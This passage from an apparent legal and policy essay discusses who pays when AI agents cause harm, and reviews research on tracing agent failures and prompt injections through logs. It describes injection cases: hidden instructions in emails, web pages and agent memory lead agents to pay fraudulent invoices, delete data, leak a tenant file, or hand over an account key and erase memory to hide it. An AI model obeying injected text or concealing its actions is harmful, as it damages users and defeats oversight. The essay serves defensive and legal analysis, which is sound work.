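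The standard also does not determine who pays. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, offers an answer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires an agent to act with reasonable care, stay within the authority the principal has given, and pass on facts the principal would want to know. The agent in the example did none of these things, but it can't pay damages, and the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents.

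Gabison and Xian analyse liability for systems built on language models through the relationship between principal and agent, drawing on the American *Restatements*. If courts treated the software like an employee, the letting agency, as the employer, would owe the builder $6,000 even if it had not been careless. The fraud would not usually change this, because an employee tricked by a fraudster is still trying to do the job. The CLAIM Act would instead make the developer pay the $6,000.

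The law on borrowed workers might suit the facts better. When a firm hires out a crane with its driver and the driver injures someone, courts ask which firm had the right to control the work that went wrong. Here, the agency told the agent to pay its bills, but the app's company wrote the standing instructions, decided which passwords the agent could use and could quickly change either. Under that test, the app's company should pay for the deleted appointments. Responsibility for the $8,000 is less clear, since the agency may have been able to limit payments and failed to do so.

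Agency law has its own limits here. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents in line, such as incentives and supervision, will work on systems that act so quickly and at such scale. A bookkeeper who fears being sacked will double-check an odd invoice. Software has no such fear, so the law has to make a company fear the consequences instead.

### Is existing law enough?

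*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better than new rules. Some lawyers who sue AI companies support this view. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several such cases, told Axios that consumer-protection and product liability law can address much of the problem while Washington is gridlocked (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

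A good argument for this is that judges can adapt a general duty of reasonable care to facts that no legislator foresaw, whereas a statute written after the Hugging Face attack may fit only attacks of that kind. The Hawley–Murphy bill already has this problem, because it covers the builder's appointments but probably not the agency's money. Ohm also praised the common law's flexibility at the Senate hearing, but he encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, so he evidently did not think flexibility was enough.

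Kevin Frazier, a researcher at the University of Texas, has argued that it is too early to rely on tort law because nobody yet agrees on good practice in AI, and that differing state rules would hurt smaller developers. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answers that blocking state law without replacing it would create a vacuum. Frazier's first point has also weakened, at least for prompt injection, because by late 2026 developers, government agencies and security researchers had all published much the same advice about approvals and limited access.

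A more serious objection is that existing law may not hold the companies liable when a criminal is involved. The Institute for Law & AI warned in a statement to US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse, because the criminal's act may break the chain of causation. It added that courts consider one set of facts at a time and may respond slowly. There is an exception for crimes that a defendant should have guarded against, and it seems to cover an injected email. But few precedents exist, and a builder who lost $6,000 is unlikely to pay for a lawsuit to set one.

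His bigger difficulty may be that some American courts would treat deleted appointments as purely financial harm, for which negligence claims are often barred. A federal law that merely required companies to take reasonable care might not remove that obstacle. A short provision allowing outsiders to recover for lost data and interrupted business would help him more.

### The case for strict liability

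Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the development of frontier AI with activities the law calls abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite. Someone whose blasting sends rubble onto a neighbour must pay for the injury, however careful they were. By October 2026, Weil was arguing in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* that the law had to change for AI companies to be held responsible for what their systems do.

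The economic argument also applies to activities less dangerous than using dynamite. Suppose the app's agent wipes outsiders' data 30 times a year, causing $6,000 of harm each time, and a $50,000 safeguard would reduce this to ten times a year. The safeguard would prevent $120,000 of harm, so a court would find the company negligent for not buying it. Once the company has bought it, the company owes nothing under negligence law for the remaining ten incidents, which cost people like the builder a total of $60,000 a year.

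Under strict liability the company pays that $60,000, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require, and to consider whether the feature is worth offering. If automatic logins earn the company $40,000 a year after the cost of the safeguard, it will keep them under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it will raise the price or drop them. Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence law controls how carefully people do something but not how much of it they do.

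The comparison with blasting or keeping a tiger is weaker for ordinary office agents, especially those that draft replies for a person to send. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and remains very risky even when people take care. Agents that read email are no longer uncommon, and their risk depends heavily on what they can do. Courts would probably hesitate to stretch the doctrine that far, so strict liability of this kind would need a statute.

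Critics also worry that a single large claim could ruin a small developer. Insurance would help, and insurers might require approval boxes, as they require locks. Premiums would be high at first because insurers have few past claims to base them on. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares approaches to liability for agents and calls for more work on combining them.

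When an agent follows instructions injected through an email, strict liability seems most reasonable for the company that runs the agent's software, and only for actions outside the task the user set. That company can see the task and the action, block the action, and spread the cost over its customers. The argument for making the model's developer pay even when it was careful is weaker if it doesn't also sell the app, because it may never learn what its customers have connected to the model.

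### The missing tool provider

None of the American proposals clearly places a duty on the independent programmer who wrote the email tool. He did nothing wrong in the original example, but he might have shared the blame if he had ignored reports that someone had stolen his publishing password, and the thief had used it to add the hidden instruction to every email the tool delivered.

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the developer of a tool that fetches email is not the agent's operator, and his tool cannot hack anything by itself. The CLAIM Act covers developers and their agents. Warner's office defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment and makes decisions with minimal human oversight, which does not describe his tool. Blackburn's draft would remove a defence that a tool provider or registry might have used, but its duty of care covers developers and deployers of AI. AB 316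 would not apply to him unless his tool itself contained AI. Singapore's framework does mention tooling providers, but it relies on contracts, and he may never have signed one.

This gap matters mainly when the programmer was careless, because existing law already covers theft and hacking if he planted the instruction himself. The builder could bring an ordinary negligence claim, but he would have to persuade a court that someone who gives away free software owes a duty to strangers whom its users' agents might harm. The CLAIM Act would probably make the developer pay for the programmer's mistake, with no clear right to recover the money from him.

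Full liability would be too much for a volunteer, who would sensibly withdraw the tool. A smaller duty would be easier to justify. The law could require anyone who publishes a tool for agents to read security reports, warn users promptly once they know that someone has tampered with it, and withdraw the affected version. A business that charges for its tool could also owe reasonable care. In the example, if the volunteer had published a warning on the day he learned of the stolen password, the app's company could have switched the tool off before the invoice arrived.

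## Experiments on finding the component at fault

The victim of an agent's mistake may know only that money or data is missing. To sue a company for carelessness, the victim has to prove which component failed, and the log of the agent's run is often the only record. Since 2025, researchers have been testing how well people and language models can find the failure in these logs.

### From 14% to 53%

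Much of this research uses Who&When, a set of failure logs released in 2025. The logs come from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different jobs, such as browsing the web or writing code, pass messages to one another. Human experts read each log and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They discussed the cases they were unsure about.

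The researchers then had language models look for the same step in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly split it in two and kept the half that seemed to contain the error. The best accuracies were about 54% for identifying the agent at fault and 14% for identifying the step.

In late 2025, *AgenTracer* introduced a small model trained to trace failures, which did up to 18% better on these logs than large commercial models. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported what seem to be the best results so far, identifying the agent at fault 72% of the time and the exact step 53% of the time. In this method, a model maps which steps used information from earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map and chooses the error that best explains the failure.

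In one log, the task was to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table, but a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists, so the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent's step as the source of the error.

Newer models explain only part of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues gave 2026 models the whole log at once, the models found the exact step only 15% to 18% of the time. With repeated halving, they found it 32% to 38% of the time.

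For liability, it also matters whether a component introduced an error or only passed it on. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tests a method that looks for this difference wherever one step uses another's result. In one example, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Across five sets of logs, the method found the decisive step 58% of the time on average, without access to the correct answers. Analysing all 1,228 failures cost about $2.

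But in the Who&When logs, only 12% of the steps that the method marked as misusing their source were decisive. So a victim who proves that an agent misread a tool's output may still be far from proving that the misreading caused the loss.

### Artificial errors and disagreeing experts

Scores are much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the researchers kept only the errors that turned success into failure, so there is little doubt about which step caused each failure. On 300 of these logs, the method of Deng and colleagues found the exact step 80% of the time.

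Real incidents are usually messier than a good run with one bad step added. Some of the artificial logs also contained clues to the inserted error. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs from one system, a mismatch between two records pointed to it. They removed those records before testing their own method.

Experts often can't agree on which steps are at fault in natural failures. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 logs and disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. Sometimes they disagreed because they had different ideas of how to do the task. One expert might expect the agent to search the web first, while another would accept an agent that began by writing code.

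According to In and colleagues, earlier tests made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. They are probably right, and a developer who wants to improve a system can fix every step that an expert criticised. But a court has to decide whether a particular defendant should pay, and each side could call an honest expert who blames the other.

Percentages can also mislead if a court applies them to a single case. The 53% figure is an average over a set of test logs, and the method's chance of being right about a particular incident could be much higher or lower. Civil claims generally require proof that something is more likely than not, so a court might mistake 53% for just enough proof.

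### Re-running the agent

An automated investigator is much better at locating a failure when it can see everything the agent saw. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failures with complete logs, including the text each component received. With these logs, an automated investigator identified the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, leaving mainly the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the investigator re-run the system to test possible causes raised the score for the step to 33%.

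In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a log doesn't show whether an event caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. They want researchers to restart the agent from a saved point, change only the suspected cause and see what happens.

Their own experiment shows how a restart can go wrong. They saved a test environment at 24 points, restored each one and compared what followed with the original run. The environment's tools failed at random. At a failure rate of 5%, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and at 20%, 20 did. Repeated restorations from the same point agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The saved files had left out the program's position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Once the researchers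 saved that too, all 24 runs matched the original.

The task's final result was the same every time, but the differences along the way could matter a great deal in a lawsuit over one email sent halfway through. This experiment used no language model, and a model running on its developer's servers may never produce exactly the same output twice. In that case, an investigator would have to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs.

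Pakhomov and Nijkamp also warn about general statistics. In one collection of safety tests, 85% of the successful attacks came through responses from outside services. The designers had put the attack there in 85% of the tasks, so the figure is not evidence that such services are especially dangerous.

### From a harmful action back to the injected text

A prompt injection can be easier to find than an ordinary mistake, because the harmful action it causes often has nothing to do with what the user asked for.

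*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searches for the injected passage within a contaminated text. It splits the text where the meaning changes, then uses a specially trained detector to find pieces that contain instructions. Finally, it looks for nearby material that doesn't fit the rest, since attackers often supply data along with their commands. On one set of standard attacks, the passages it found matched the real injections with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match.

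The researchers also designed eight attacks to defeat the method, for example by scattering full stops through the injected text or putting the data before the instruction. The scores fell only to between 0.86 and 0.96. But the researchers assumed that someone already knew the text was contaminated. If a company relies on an automatic detector to start the search, an attack that gets past the detector won't trigger one.

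An injection can also stay in an agent's memory until the agent retrieves it for a later task. *AttnTrace* (2025) tested this on a healthcare agent with three malicious texts planted in its memory, and traced the agent's harmful actions back to them.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a different system from *AgenTracer*, reconstructs the whole attack. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download some software from a website and upload it to GitHub. A hidden instruction on the website makes the agent give the attacker a key to the user's account and later clear its own memory, while it carries on with the user's task. An investigator who noticed only the missing memory would need to find out quickly that the key had been leaked.

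The method starts from the suspicious action and goes back to the user's request to determine what the user authorised, including any limits on recipients or amounts. It marks the tool calls that went beyond this, then traces them backwards, using the model's recorded reasoning to connect them. If they trace back to outside content, the method reports an injection. Otherwise, the agent may have made its own mistake.

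The researchers tested the method on 600 successful attacks, mixed with records of 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. The method found the exact line where the injected text entered the log in 94% of cases. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, Codex and OpenClaw scored about 70% when asked to investigate the logs directly. The method wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps as unauthorised.

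These results depend on good records. When the researchers connected tool calls by their order alone, without the recorded reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74%. They also acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what led to its action.

The study assumed that attackers could not alter the logs, and it did not test attackers who knew how the method worked. Such an attacker might hide a command in a set-up manual that the user had told the agent to follow, because the method can treat the manual's steps as authorised. *AttriGuard* (2026) warns that fixed sets of attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Its own test gave the attacker 200 attempts at each case, with feedback on what the defence had blocked. Until someone tests *AgentTracer* in a similar way, its 94% is best read as a result against attackers who weren't trying to avoid it.

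None of these methods would have uncovered the postmark-mcp theft, which left no trace in the agent's log.

### Two necessary causes and one careless party

Lawyers call something a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test for a decisive error is almost the same, so a successful trace could give a court useful evidence of factual cause. But a negligence claim also requires a breach of duty, and many factual causes involve no carelessness.

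Suppose a letting agency's manager asks an AI agent to compare roofing suppliers' prices and email her the result. A search tool returns a supplier's page with a hidden instruction to send the agency's tenant file to an outside address. The AI agent has permission to email anyone, although it only needs to email the manager for this task. It sends the file, and the agency spends $20,000 dealing with the leak.

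An investigator re-runs the task 100 times in each of four versions:

| Supplier's page | Agent may email | Runs in which the file leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | Anyone | 40 |
| Clean | Anyone | 0 |
| Poisoned | Only the manager | 0 |
| Clean | Only the manager | 0 |

Cleaning the page prevents all 40 leaks, and so does restricting the permission. The leaks therefore required both the uncleaned page and the unrestricted permission, so each is a factual cause of the whole loss. The experiment gives no reason to split the $20,000 equally or in any other proportion. The manager's request was also necessary for the leaks, although she did nothing wrong.

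The search tool's provider returned the page as its author had written it. The provider was probably not careless if nobody had warned it about the page, but it might have been if it had received a specific report the day before and ignored it. The results in the table would be the same in both cases.

Responsibility for the permission also depends on facts that re-running the agent can't show. The orchestrator's company may have let the agent email anyone by default, without warning customers of the danger. Or it may have supplied a safe setting that the agency turned off despite a clear warning.

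A method that looks for the earliest bad step would probably identify the search result or the model's decision to obey it. It might miss the permission, which isn't a step in the log because someone set it before the run began. Yet the permission may be the strongest evidence of carelessness.

Researchers sometimes label the component at fault according to their view of each component's duty. When one component makes an error and a later component that is supposed to check for it misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checker rather than to the component that made the first error. This rule is sensible for engineers, but it would be a poor one for a court to adopt unknowingly, because the law can hold both a careless builder and a careless inspector responsible.

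The test can also clear everyone. If two suppliers' pages had contained the same instruction and either alone would have caused the leak, cleaning only one would not have stopped it, so neither page would count as necessary. Courts have faced this problem when separate fires merged and destroyed a house, and they generally don't let the people who started the fires avoid liability by blaming each other.

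### What the log should contain

| Record | What it helps to show |
|---|---|
| The text the model received at each step, and where it came from | Where a false claim or hidden instruction entered |
| Each tool call and result, with the tool's version and description | Whether the tool gave a bad result or the agent misread a good one |
| The model's version, settings and standing instructions | Who shaped the agent's behaviour, and what to re-run |
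| Permissions, and who set them | Whether the agent had more access than the task required |
| Approval boxes exactly as the user saw them, and the answers | Whether the user had a real chance to prevent the harm |
| Warnings and outside reports, with dates | What each company knew |

Chen and colleagues recorded much of the first three rows. Removing only the inputs lowered their investigator's accuracy in identifying the step from 30% to 19%, and removing only the system's description and configuration lowered it to 23%. The last three rows matter more for fault than for factual cause.

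A short log may show what a company knew, but it is often not enough to find an injection, which may be one sentence in a long web page. If the page has since changed, nobody can recover that sentence unless someone kept a copy.

### Standards, and a duty to keep records

Several organisations are working on parts of this problem. In a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes the OpenTelemetry project's conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decisions in a common format. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, with identity as a priority. A community group at the web standards body W3C is working on how agents identify and find one another.

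Identity matters because a victim can't tell whom to sue from a log entry that names only "research agent 3". But these standards only describe how to keep records, and companies can ignore them. Srinivasan therefore proposes a legal duty to log every handoff between agents. The log would record which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao (2026) similarly makes logs the main evidence in a wider framework for liability and includes forensic logging in the developer's duty of care.

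A duty limited to handoffs between agents would not cover the roofing example, where only one agent was involved and the hidden instruction came from a tool. The duty should also cover tool calls and changes to permissions.

American litigants must already preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit. That duty does not help if the company never created the log, or deleted it on a normal schedule before anyone noticed the harm. The six-year record-keeping rule in the Future of Life Institute's model bill would help, but it covers only developers of the most capable models. For an ordinary office agent, a more proportionate rule might require companies to keep full logs for a few months and preserve the relevant part as soon as someone reports an incident.

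### Privacy, cost and control of the evidence

Full logs would contain tenants' bank details, private emails and false accusations about people who don't know the log exists. The logs would attract thieves, and a leak could do more harm than the original incident. Companies could reduce the danger by encrypting the text, leaving out passwords and limiting who may read it. They could also let the customer hold the full text while the orchestrator's company keeps a hash, which would reveal any later change to the text, but the customer might then lose the only copy.

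Storing the logs need not cost much. If an agent made 300 calls and each added 2,000 tokens to the prompt, a log that saved every prompt in full would contain about 90 million tokens. Saving only the new text each time would reduce this to 600,000 tokens, or roughly 2.4 megabytes of English text, and an investigator could still rebuild every prompt. Protecting the logs and answering requests for them would probably cost more than storing them, and a volunteer who gives away a tool could struggle to do either.

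The company with the best log is often the likely defendant, and it could delete an embarrassing entry or release only the parts that show someone else at fault. European courts will be able to order disclosure in product liability cases, but an order can't restore missing entries. As a precaution, the company can include in each entry a hash of the previous one and regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. If anyone later changed an earlier entry, the hashes would no longer match. Matching hashes would not prove that the entries were accurate when the company made them, so it would help if tool providers kept brief records of their own for comparison.

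The defendant may also be the only party able to re-run the agent. A victim can't normally run a model on its developer's servers, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by the time the case reaches court. A duty to preserve the log would be much less useful if the developer could discard the model a week later. For serious incidents, the law could require the developer to keep that version available and let an independent examiner test it on the developer's servers. The victim could then find out which component was at fault without the developer handing over its model.
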